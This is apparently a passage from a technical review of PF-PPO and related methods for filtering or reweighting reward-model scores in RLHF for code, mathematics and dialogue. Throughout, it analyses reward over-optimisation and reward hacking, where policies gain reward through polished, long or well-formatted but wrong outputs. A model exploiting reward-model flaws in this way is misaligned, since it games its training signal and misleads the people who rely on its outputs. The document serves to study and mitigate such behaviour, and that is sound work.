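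An appendix compares two correct answers to a programming problem, which is to find every node in a directed graph whose paths all lead to a dead end. The policy trained with PF-PPO explored the graph with a recursive function, while the one trained with PPO-S used a queue to work backwards from the dead ends. Zhang and Shen say that PF-PPO's answers tend to be more standard, more concise and easier to read. In this example, its code is 33 lines long, compared with 39 for PPO-S.

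Shorter code can be less safe. On a chain of several thousand nodes, the recursive function would exceed Python's default recursion limit, but the version with the queue would not. The reward model may also score readable code higher, as the low reward for the compact fraction program suggested. A policy that writes more readable code may therefore have learned to get higher scores without necessarily writing more correct programs.

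### Mathematics and general tasks

When Zhang and Shen replaced the reward model with an exact answer check in mathematics, PF-PPO scored 83.8% on Ape210K and PPO-S scored 82.1%. Filtering may not have contributed to that gain, since switching from PPO-S to PPO-M raised code scores by 1.2 to 4.6 points without a filter.

If filtering did help, it could have done so by changing the mix of right and wrong answers. On a problem that the policy solves 82% of the time, BW would raise the share of wrong responses in training from 18% to about 31%, because one wrong response in a group of five is enough to fill half of BW's selection.

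A broader test used Doubao, ByteDance's language model, on several kinds of task at once. Most areas gained 1 to 2 points with PF-PPO, which suggests that the method can work outside code and mathematics. But the code score fell by 0.2 points, even though Zhang and Shen had designed the method for code, where they expected moderate rewards to be least reliable. The benefit of filtering may therefore depend more on the reward model and policy than on the type of task.

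### An independent test with GRPO

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), who have a competing method, have since compared BR and BW with unfiltered training in *GEOALIGN*. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on two tasks, using GRPO instead of PPO. The mathematics task used 16 responses per prompt and a verifiable reward of 1 or 0. The dialogue task used eight responses per prompt and rewards from the learned reward model ArmoRM. Qwen-MAX, a larger language model, judged the dialogue answers in pairs, in both orders, and gave each a score between 0 and 1.

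| Method | Mathematics, 1.7B | Mathematics, 4B | Dialogue, 1.7B | Dialogue, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no filter | 39.81 | 54.78 | 0.8354 | 0.8672 |
| BR | 38.28 | 54.42 | 0.8556 | 0.8771 |
| BW | 38.78 | 53.03 | 0.8396 | 0.8660 |
| PODS | 39.58 | 55.13 | 0.8339 | 0.8594 |

With the learned reward, BR beat unfiltered GRPO for both models, and BW made almost no difference. With verifiable rewards, both filters did worse than unfiltered GRPO.

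The losses in mathematics are probably real. Each figure is an average over six benchmarks and the last five evaluations of a run, not the score of its best checkpoint. BW scored below GRPO on all six benchmarks for both models, and BR scored below GRPO in nine of the twelve comparisons. In three repeated runs of unfiltered GRPO on the smaller model, accuracy after 100 steps had a standard deviation of only 0.15 points, but Zhou, Ling and colleagues did not repeat the runs with BR and BW. The average also counts 40 problems from one competition as much as 675 from another, and BR's largest loss on the smaller model, 4.0 points, was on the set of 40.

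These losses are expected under the argument for filtering, which assumes that some rewards are wrong. If every reward is right, a filter removes no errors and only leaves fewer responses to learn from. PF-PPO did gain with an exact answer check, but Zhang and Shen compared it with PPO-S, whereas the GRPO baseline trains on all 16 responses together. This difference in baselines could explain why filtering did better in one comparison and not in the other.

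PODS, Xu and colleagues' method of keeping the responses whose rewards vary most, scored within 0.4 points of GRPO in mathematics. Their own tests mainly showed faster training, so similar final accuracy is unsurprising. PODS may also lose less information than BW, which keeps only two responses regardless of group size.

BR's gain in dialogue is the best independent evidence for PF-PPO. Other comparisons by Zhou, Ling and colleagues support it indirectly. On the smaller model, their own method won 68% of comparisons with unfiltered GRPO and lost 11%, but it won only 54% against BR and lost 14%. This difference is consistent with BR being stronger than unfiltered GRPO.

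The gains from BR differed between the two models. On the smaller model, BR raised helpfulness by 0.032 and harmlessness by 0.009. On the larger model, harmlessness rose by 0.029 but helpfulness fell by 0.009. The judge is also a language model and may share some of the reward model's preferences, such as for a certain style.

On the smaller model, the judge preferred BR's answers to GRPO's, even though BR's reward from ArmoRM was slightly lower (0.0832 against 0.0839). Zhang and Shen found something similar in code, where PF-PPO passed more tests than PPO-M at about the same reward. Both results fit the claim that filtering reduces over-optimisation. They would also fit a filter that only slows training, if the unfiltered policy had already trained past its best point. Comparing the two policies' judge scores at equal reward throughout training would help to separate these explanations.

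### Adding errors on purpose

Zhou, Ling and colleagues also corrupted the smaller model's rewards. In mathematics, they flipped the rewards of a random 5% of responses. In dialogue, they gave a share of the below-average responses the highest reward in their group, and a share of the above-average ones the lowest. The table shows accuracy for mathematics and the average ArmoRM reward for dialogue.

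| Method | Mathematics, clean | Mathematics, 5% errors | Dialogue, clean | Dialogue, 5% errors | Dialogue, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no filter | 39.81 | 36.98 | 0.0839 | 0.0826 | 0.0808 |
| BR | 38.28 | 37.15 | 0.0832 | 0.0820 | 0.0797 |
| BW | 38.79 | 35.09 | 0.0830 | 0.0809 | 0.0788 |
| PODS | 39.58 | 37.25 | 0.0824 | 0.0814 | 0.0798 |

In mathematics, the flips lowered BW's score the most, by 3.7 points, compared with 2.8 for unfiltered GRPO and 1.1 for BR. BR finished 0.17 points above GRPO, which is too small a difference to count as an improvement, but it was clearly less sensitive to the errors. In dialogue, both filters' scores fell further than GRPO's when the error rate reached 10%.

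A calculation made for this report may explain why the flips affected BR and BW so differently. Suppose that all 16 responses in a group are wrong and one flipped reward marks a wrong response as right. Unfiltered GRPO gives that response an advantage of 3.87, so its average effect across the 16 training responses is 3.87/16, or 0.24. BW instead trains on only the falsely accepted response and one of the others. If GRPO recalculates the advantages from these two, they become +1 and −1, and the average effect of the error is 1/2, or 0.5.

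The opposite error occurs when all 16 responses are right and a flip makes one of them look wrong. BW always selects the falsely rejected response as the worst. BR gives half of its weight to a response with the highest reward and divides the rest equally among the other 15, so the falsely rejected one gets only a thirtieth of the weight.

| Single flipped reward in a group of 16 | GRPO | BR | BW |
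|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong response accepted, the other 15 wrong | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Right response rejected, the other 15 right | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

BW roughly doubles the effect of a flip, both in groups where the policy always fails the problem and in groups where it always solves it. BR doubles the effect in the first kind of group but reduces it in the second. Without errors, these groups would produce no update. At a 5% error rate, a group contains 0.8 flips on average, so many of these groups would contain at least one.

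The design of the corruption tests puts PF-PPO at a disadvantage. PF-PPO assumes that most errors have moderate rewards, and neither test creates errors of that kind. A pass/fail reward has no moderate values, so every flipped reward is at one end of the range. In dialogue, the corrupted responses received the highest or lowest reward in their group, and BW takes its training data from those extremes. The tests do show how much performance suffers when the assumption is wrong. A fairer test would add the same number of errors only to middle-ranked responses and check whether BR and BW then lose less performance than GRPO.

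### Differences in algorithm, group size and tuning

The two sets of experiments may disagree partly because they used different algorithms. Zhou and colleagues showed in *EasyPPO* that filtering the critic's data shifts PPO's baseline. GRPO has no critic, so a filter could help one algorithm and not the other, even with identical rewards.

The effect of filtering prompts instead of responses also depends on the algorithm. Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on two puzzle games and two kinds of mathematics problem, keeping only prompts whose rewards varied widely. The filter raised the average score by 6.9 points under PPO but by only 2.9 under DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Nearly all the gain under PPO came from the games. In mathematics, PPO without the filter already scored 92.6% and 97.9%, so there was little room to improve.

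BW is a harsher filter in the GRPO tests because the groups are larger. Zhang and Shen chose from five responses, while the GRPO tests had eight in dialogue and 16 in mathematics. In the constant-noise model, keeping only the best and worst responses retains 72% of the unfiltered signal-to-noise ratio in a group of five and 60% in a group of eight. Scoring errors among the middle responses must therefore be larger before BW helps. A version that kept the top and bottom fifth of each group would be closer to the original and might have done better.

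The learning rate is another possible cause. A filter changes both the number of updates and their typical size, so a rate that suits filtered training may not suit the baseline. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO? (2026)* tested this with a filter that uses a critic to choose prompts, running each configuration with 24 random seeds. Unfiltered GRPO with a retuned learning rate came within half a point of the filter's mean accuracy. On one of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the filter's lead faded by the end of training when both methods used a decaying learning rate.

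Zhang and Shen list one policy learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, for all their PPO runs. PPO-M makes two and a half times as many updates as PF-PPO at that rate, so a lower rate might suit it better. The gap between PPO-M and BR on HumanEval is 2.1 to 2.7 points. Running both methods at three or four learning rates, with several seeds each, would show how much of that gap remains.

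## Whether the highest rewards can be trusted

PF-PPO's BR and BW filters take half their training data from the top-ranked response to each prompt, because Zhang and colleagues found that programs with high rewards usually work. Research on reward over-optimisation, in which reward keeps rising while actual quality stalls or falls, finds the most damaging errors among the highest rewards. If the same is true of PF-PPO's reward models, the filters concentrate training on the worst errors.

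### Why the highest of several rewards is usually too high

Suppose five programs each have an actual score of 0.5, and the reward model adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the five rewards will average 0.73, which overstates the actual score because the program with the highest reward is the one with the most positive error.

When programs differ in quality, a high reward reflects both merit and luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the split. If the reward is the actual score $s$ plus an independent error $e$ that averages zero, and both are normally distributed, then

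$$\mathbb{E}(s \mid r) = \bar{s} + (r - \bar{s})\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If actual scores average 0, and the variances of the scores and the reward model's errors are both 1, the best of five responses has an average reward of 1.64 and an average actual score of 0.82. For the best of 100, these averages rise to 3.55 and 1.77. Choosing from more responses increases both the overestimate and the actual quality. Halving every reward would remove the overestimate without changing any ranks, so this kind of error does little harm to a filter based on rank. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only kind of error, a higher reward would always mean a higher actual score on average.

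Quality can decline if errors are worse in some regions than in others. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a straight line predicts the outcomes of past treatments accurately and with good calibration. But the treatment with the best predicted outcome has no benefit, because the line is wrong in a region with little data and optimisation selects a treatment from that region.

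### Curves that rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treating its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then used these either to select responses from a 1.2-billion-parameter policy or to train the policy. As optimisation continued, the true reward first rose and then fell.

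They described the curves in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning respectively, the gain in true reward was

$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β is not the KL coefficient. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and once $d$ exceeds $\alpha/\beta$ the selected responses are worse than random ones. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using groups of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for groups of up to 60,000.

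Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in true reward to the policy moving away from the responses the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. A KL penalty did not improve the true reward at a given distance from the starting policy. It had an effect similar to stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

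*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a small calculation to show how rare errors can produce such a curve. A policy chooses among five outputs, and the reward model overrates two bad ones that the policy rarely produces at first. With mild optimisation, the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 because the policy mainly moves towards good outputs. With stronger optimisation, it falls to 0.40 because the two bad outputs become common.

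### Why errors at the top can dominate

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, a separate team from PF-PPO's, give a mathematical reason to worry most about high rewards. The usual objective, reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient β, has a known best policy:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The probability of a response therefore grows exponentially with its reward. To isolate the effect of ranking errors, they measure true quality as a percentile among the starting policy's responses, from 0 to 1. They then let the reward model put these responses in the wrong order while keeping the overall distribution of rewards the same. Let $q(u)$ be the true percentile of a response with reward $u$. Their theorem states that the KL divergence does not depend on the ordering, and that the average true percentile after training is

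$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

This is also the policy's win rate, the chance that its response beats one from the starting policy. With β = 0.1, a response at the top of the reward range gets 148 times as much weight as one in the middle. The formula gives the following win rates for two reward models that each reverse the order of half the responses.

| KL divergence | Correct order | Bottom half reversed | Top half reversed |
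|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 74% | 72% | 63% |
| 1.30 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 2.91 | 98% | 98% | 52% |

Near the starting policy, all three reward models give similar results. Further away, errors in the bottom half no longer matter, while errors in the top half undo nearly all the improvement. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' simulations, correctly ranking just the top 10% of responses brought the win rate close to the best possible at moderate KL divergence, even when the reward model misranked the rest.

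The theorem describes only the policy at the end of optimisation, and errors at moderate rewards can still slow training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a policy can stall near a bad response whose reward is above the policy's average but below that of the best response. The buggy plain sort from the first example fits this description, with a reward of 0.9 against an average of 0.5 and a maximum of 1.2. Dropping it, as BW does, could speed up training even if errors at the highest rewards determine the final policy.

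### Testing the claim with rubrics

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained policies. Their rewards came from rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, and a smaller model used it to grade responses. To improve a rubric, GPT-4.1 compared two answers and added criteria that distinguished them. The answers came either from a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) or from a great one (Gemini 2.5 Pro). In the final version, they came from a range of leading models.

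The table shows how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's preference between two strong answers or two weak ones. The last column shows how often a policy trained with that kind of rubric on medical questions beat a fixed opponent, Qwen3-8B.

| Rubric | Strong answers | Weak answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| Refined on one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
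| Refined on one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Refined on four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Refined on four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

Agreement on strong answers is below 50% because ties count as errors. The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows. The rubric refined on a great pair was slightly worse at judging weak answers but 3.6 points better at judging strong ones, and its policy's win rate was 4.1 points higher. The last row fits this pattern less well, since its win rate rose while its accuracy on strong answers fell.

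In longer runs, policies trained with the original rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained with the most refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so it could have favoured answers that met its own criteria. But scores also rose on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by experts, from 0.300 with the first rubric in the table to 0.351 with the last.

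### Wrong answers with the highest rewards

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a reward model on GSM8K, a set of math problems with definite right answers. Llama-3.2-3B wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and the reward model chose one. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when the reward model chose from all 512.

One wrong answer had a reward in the 99.8th percentile. In the problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. Raymond therefore does 200 pounds, 100 more than David. The answer correctly gives David's amount as 100 pounds and repeats that Raymond does half as much as Sarah, but then halves David's amount instead and gives the difference as 50. The explanation is long and orderly, and a reward model that responds to those features would not detect the error.

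Yu and colleagues reduced the problem by lowering the rewards of unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers, and treated a large prediction error as a sign that an answer was unusual. With this penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 answers. The wrong laundry answer also omitted the required final-answer line, so the penalty may have worked partly by detecting bad formatting.

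The highest scores can be unreliable for code too. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt, and compared the pass rate of the four highest-scored responses with that of all 32. The top four had a lower pass rate in six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with stricter tests. With InternLM2-7B, choosing the highest-scored of 32 programs gave a pass rate 17.1 points lower than choosing one at random.

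The highest-scoring wrong programs were more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer, and more of them ran without syntax errors and included documentation, much like the early-bracket program in PF-PPO's appendix. But these six reward models were poor at ranking programs in general, not just the highest-scoring ones, with pairwise accuracies between 39% and 54%. The other seven reward models gave their highest scores to programs that passed more often than average.

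### PF-PPO's evidence

Zhang and colleagues can point to two results. First, R-squared on the responses that BW selects fell only from 0.952 to 0.946 over an ordinary RLHF run. Second, PF-PPO's policy passed more tests than PPO-M's at a similar reward, although PF-PPO's training data contained a larger share of top-ranked responses. If those responses had been the main source of harmful errors, PF-PPO should have done worse.

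The second result is the better evidence, though PF-PPO's smaller number of updates could also explain it. R-squared cannot show whether the highest rewards can be trusted, because it hardly depends on the order of the top responses. Suppose programs with rewards of −1, −0.9 and −0.8 pass 5%, 8% and 10% of the time, while those with rewards of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 pass 95%, 92% and 90% of the time. The reward model ranks the bad programs correctly but the good ones backwards. R-squared is still 0.99, because nearly all the variation in pass rates is between the two groups.

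*Chasing the Tail* is about the order of responses, which R-squared does not measure. A reward model could therefore satisfy PF-PPO's criterion and fail the one in *Chasing the Tail*. The disagreement also depends on how far training moves the policy from its starting point and on how responses to the task are scored.

### How far the policy has moved

A reward model that can reliably pick the best of five responses may be unreliable when picking the best of thousands. Suppose half of a policy's programs work, and rewards are normally distributed within each group. Working programs have a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Broken programs have a mean of 0 and a larger standard deviation of 1.5, because the reward model misjudges some of them badly. It ranks a working program above a broken one 71% of the time.

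| Number of programs to choose from | Chance that the highest-scored one works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 6% |

With five programs, BW would have good training data, since the top one works 65% of the time and the bottom one only 23%. With 10,000, the top program is almost always broken, because broken programs' rewards have a lower mean but a wider spread, and the spread matters more at very high rewards. Gui and colleagues prove this in general for normally distributed errors. When the error has the same distribution for every response, normal errors never make the top-scoring response worse as the group grows, but if very large errors are common enough, that response eventually becomes no better than a random one.

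PF-PPO chooses from only five responses to each prompt, but it does so repeatedly. In this example, about 39 of the 15,000 responses in one pass over the prompts would have rewards above 4. Nearly all of them would rank first in their group, and about three-quarters would be broken. If the broken responses shared a style that the policy could learn, training would make that style more common, and the top-ranked response in a group of five would start to resemble the top-ranked response in a group of 10,000.

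How far a policy can safely move depends partly on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2\min\big(K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\big)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, $K$ the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. In the paper's experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

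PF-PPO's general code reward model was trained on 7,000 comparisons, and its LeetCode reward model on 400. If $p$ were the same for both, the limit on useful KL divergence would be at most 2.9 lower for LeetCode. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat random guessing, but they also mention internal results that contradict this threshold. The threshold may also not apply to PF-PPO's reward model, which started from a model already fine-tuned on code.

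How far the highest rewards can be trusted depends on which policy wrote the responses, as well as on how far that policy has moved from its starting point. When Eurus-7B, one of Gui and colleagues' reward models, scored programs by Llama-3-8B, its top-scored programs had a pass rate 13.0 points above average, but when it scored programs by Claude 3 Haiku, the pass rate of its top-scored programs was 12.7 points below average. PF-PPO's reward models were trained on the fine-tuned policy's own responses, which should make their highest rewards more trustworthy early in training.

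### Pass/fail scores and graded quality

On a pass/fail task, how a reward model ranks two working programs does not affect their actual scores. If half of the starting policy's programs work, they occupy the top half of the quality scale, so reversing the order within that half does not affect the pass rate. At a KL divergence of 2.91, the win rate in the earlier table is only 52%, but nearly every program passes. On a medical question, however, the same reversal makes the policy more likely to give adequate advice than excellent advice.

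This protection depends on how often the starting policy succeeds. If only 20% of its programs work, the top half contains many broken ones, and reversing the ranking within that half puts them first. At a KL divergence of 1.30, the pass rate would fall from 20% to about 4%. PF-PPO's starting policy solved 74% of HumanEval problems but only 15% of LeetCode problems, so errors in the highest rewards should hurt most on LeetCode. BR's gain over PPO-M on LeetCode is weak evidence that the reward model made no error this severe on those problems.

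PF-PPO's assumption is therefore most plausible in a short run on a pass/fail task that the policy already solves fairly often, with a reward model trained on that policy's responses. Errors in the highest rewards are more likely to determine the result in a long run, on tasks with graded quality, or when the reward model was trained on other models' responses.

A developer could check whether the highest rewards can be trusted during training by comparing, at each checkpoint, the actual score of the top-ranked response with the average for its group. This is a small version of Gui and colleagues' test, and for code it requires only running the tests on responses the policy has already written. If the difference shrinks while many programs still fail, the highest rewards are becoming less informative and the reward model needs new comparison data. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, collecting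 these data in $k$ evenly spaced rounds would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final true reward, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round.

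## Filters that use other signs of unreliability

PF-PPO uses only a reward's rank to assess it, so it treats an overrated program at the top of its group as one of the best training examples. Other methods also use other signs that a reward may be wrong, such as disagreement between reward models, a second judge's scores, or the response's position among the reward model's internal representations.

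### Uncertainty estimates

One way to find doubtful rewards is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. A common rule lowers the average reward by a multiple of the variance between the models. Hahami and colleagues derive this rule and two others from a single formula. They treat the reward as a random quantity with distribution $p$ and let an adversary shift that distribution downwards, at a KL cost with coefficient β. The lowest value the adversary can reach is

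$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big(e^{-r/\beta}\big)$$

This equals the average reward when β is very large and the lowest reward from any model when β is close to zero. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it equals $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$, which is the common rule.

For example, suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 1 and the other two give it −1. The average is 0.6. The formula lowers it to 0.18 with β = 1 and to −0.84 with β = 0.1. The version for normal distributions gives 0.24 with β = 1 and −2.96 with β = 0.1, and −2.96 is lower than any of the ten rewards. Small ensembles also estimate the variance imprecisely. With five reward models, the standard error of the estimate is about 71% of the variance.

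Hahami and colleagues also show that uncertainty can increase a response's reward. A Bayesian version of the argument, with no adversary, reverses both signs in the formula and raises the example's reward to 0.81 with β = 1. Lowering uncertain rewards is therefore a choice to guard against the worst case. Their argument is theoretical and depends on the ensemble's variance reflecting its real chance of error.

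An ensemble also has to fit in memory during training. In 2024, Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, showed how to estimate uncertainty from one reward model. A typical reward model turns a response into a long list of numbers, $h$, and its final layer multiplies them by weights $w$ to give the reward. The estimate compares a response's $h$ with those of the responses in the reward model's training data:

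$$U = b\sqrt{h^\top M^{-1} h}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i h_i h_i^\top$$

Here $b$ and λ are constants. Suppose 99 training responses point in one direction and one points at right angles to them. With λ = 1 and all vector lengths equal to 1, a new response has an uncertainty of $0.1b$ in the common direction and $0.71b$ in the rare one. The estimate is only a guide for real models, because the theorem behind it assumes an infinitely wide network.

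Their method, AdvPO, then trains the policy against the least favourable final-layer weights that are still plausible:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{w'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big(r_{w'}(x,y)\big) - \mathbb{E}\big(r_{w'}(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The reference responses $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ can be any acceptable answers. AdvPO uses one set of weights for all responses, whereas an ensemble penalty assumes the worst about each response separately. Zhang, Ton and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic, and argue that too much pessimism prevents a policy from finding better responses.

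### From uncertainty to weights

A penalty teaches the policy to avoid uncertain responses, whereas a lower weight reduces their influence without treating them as bad. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose such weights for GRPO in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their method, UARM, trains a reward model to predict several quantiles of a response's rating instead of one number. It then uses conformal prediction, which adjusts prediction intervals on held-out data until they contain the true rating at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. UARM treats a reward with a wide interval as unreliable.

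UARM converts the interval width into a noise variance $n_i$ for each response. It subtracts the group's average noise variance from the variance of its rewards, which leaves an estimate $S$ of the variance due to real differences in quality. With $\mu$ as the group's mean reward, the new advantage is

$$\tilde{A}_i = \frac{S}{S + n_i} \cdot \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sqrt{S}}$$

Suppose the noise variance is 0.6 for the buggy plain sort in the four-function example and 0.04 for each of the other three. The variance of the rewards is 0.345 and the average noise variance is 0.18, so $S$ is 0.165.

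| Response | Actual score | Weight | GRPO advantage | UARM advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set, then sort | 1 | 0.80 | +1.19 | +1.39 |
| Plain sort | 0 | 0.22 | +0.68 | +0.21 |
| Two loops | 1 | 0.80 | −0.51 | −0.59 |
| Crash | 0 | 0.80 | −1.36 | −1.59 |

The plain sort loses most of its influence, but training discourages the working two-loop function slightly more than before. The overrated plain sort still raises the group's mean, because UARM does not weight the mean. The same thing happens in Pan and colleagues' motivating example, where a padded answer has a reward of 20, a good one has 8, and the group mean is 9. UARM can shrink the padded answer's advantage almost to zero, but the good answer's advantage stays negative.

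The noise formula also seems to overstate the noise. It divides the full width of the interval by the normal quantile (1.645 for 90% coverage), although only half the width corresponds to that quantile. For normally distributed errors, this makes the estimated noise variance four times too large. A group would then contribute almost nothing to training once actual noise accounted for a quarter of the variance in its rewards.

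Pan and colleagues tested how well the intervals identify accurate predictions. On UltraFeedback, a set of rated responses, the mean squared error was 0.383 for the half of the responses with the narrowest intervals. An ordinary reward model had an error of 1.481 on random halves, and the best of the other uncertainty methods had an error of 0.403 on the half where its uncertainty was lowest. Each method made its own predictions, so part of the improvement over the ordinary reward model may come from better predictions rather than better selection.

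Pan and colleagues say in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but their experiments test only the prediction of ratings, and they leave wider tests of policy training to future work. UARM also needs numerical ratings for its intervals to cover. The usual comparison data, which PF-PPO's reward models learned from, contains no such ratings.

### How easily an advantage changes sign

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look for advantages that may have the wrong sign. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates the smallest change to the reward model's final-layer weights that would reverse a response's advantage. If $\bar{h}$ is the average of $h$ over the group, the advantage is $A_j = w^\top(h_j - \bar{h})$. A change of length ε in $w$ can move it by at most $\varepsilon\lVert h_j - \bar{h}\rVert$, so the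 smallest change that reverses the sign is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar{h}\rVert}$$

The method then multiplies each advantage by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta_j$. With ε = 0.3 and made-up distances from the average, the four functions give the following results.

| Response | Advantage | Distance from average | Δ | Weight | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set, then sort | +0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.57 | +0.40 |
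| Plain sort | +0.4 | 1.6 | 0.25 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| Two loops | −0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Crash | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.50 |

SignCert-PO can give a response a negative weight, which reverses its update. It sets ε so that a fixed share of each batch has a negative weight, which was 40% in the setting with the largest gain. At a distance of 1, a response with an advantage of +0.01 would end up with an advantage of −0.29, and one with −0.01 would end up with +0.29. SignCert-PO therefore trains in the opposite direction on much of the middle of a group, which BW mostly drops.

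Substituting the formula for the advantage into Δ gives $\|w\|\,|\cos\theta|$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and the response's difference from its group. A response counts as fragile if it differs from the others mainly in ways that do not affect its reward. If the reward model overrates neat code, and a program stands out mainly by being neat, its advantage counts as robust.

Ono and colleagues compared methods by training small reward models on the preferences of a larger model, which they also used to judge the results. For the 3-billion-parameter policy, the larger model was GPT-4.1 Nano. The table shows how often each policy's response beat a reference response. The baseline is Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. BSPO keeps the policy close to the kinds of response it already produced.

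| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B | Seconds per step, Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 | 47.9 | |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 | 7.5 |
| Three reward models, variance penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 | 46.9 | 7.5 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 31.3 | 43.8 | 9.9 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 36.0 | 48.6 | 10.9 |
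| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 50.8 | 7.5 |

SignCert-PO beat AdvPO in all four tests and took about a third less time per step in the one test that was timed. Ono and colleagues found no public code for AdvPO, so they wrote their own version. They tuned every method on the same win rate that they report. Gemma, a language model from another family, ranked the Pythia policies in the same order.

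The largest gain, 39 points on Pythia 1B, is mostly due to when training stopped. Dr. GRPO's win rate peaked at 55.8% before it collapsed, and SignCert-PO's peaked at 62.1%, so stopping each at its peak would have reduced the gap to about 6 points. Updating the reward model during training to suit the policy's changing responses raised Dr. GRPO's final score to 57.6%, almost as high as SignCert-PO's.

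When 10% of updates were reversed instead of 40%, SignCert-PO scored 20.3%, no better than the baseline. Ono and colleagues also trained the reward model on 20 times as many comparisons, which caused overfitting. In single runs with this reward model, Dr. GRPO scored 64.1% and SignCert-PO scored at most 56.1%.

In another test, they replaced Δ with the size of the advantage alone, which is how far the reward lies from the group's average. This version scored 54.3%, so the reward itself accounted for 33 of the 39 points gained over Dr. GRPO. PF-PPO uses much the same information, because it favours the highest- and lowest-reward responses in a group. However, the comparison did not include PF-PPO, and it covered summaries and instructions but not code.

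### Agreement between step scores and outcomes

A second judge can expose errors that don't show in the first judge's scores. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, combine an answer check with a step-level reward model to find solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26% of the solutions with correct answers written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In one, the policy gave the correct number of weighings for identifying a counterfeit coin, although the first weighing in its solution could not have provided any information.

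Their method, PROF, first separates right and wrong answers. For a solution with $H$ steps, it calculates

$$c = \left(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t - \lambda\, \mathbb{1}\right) s$$

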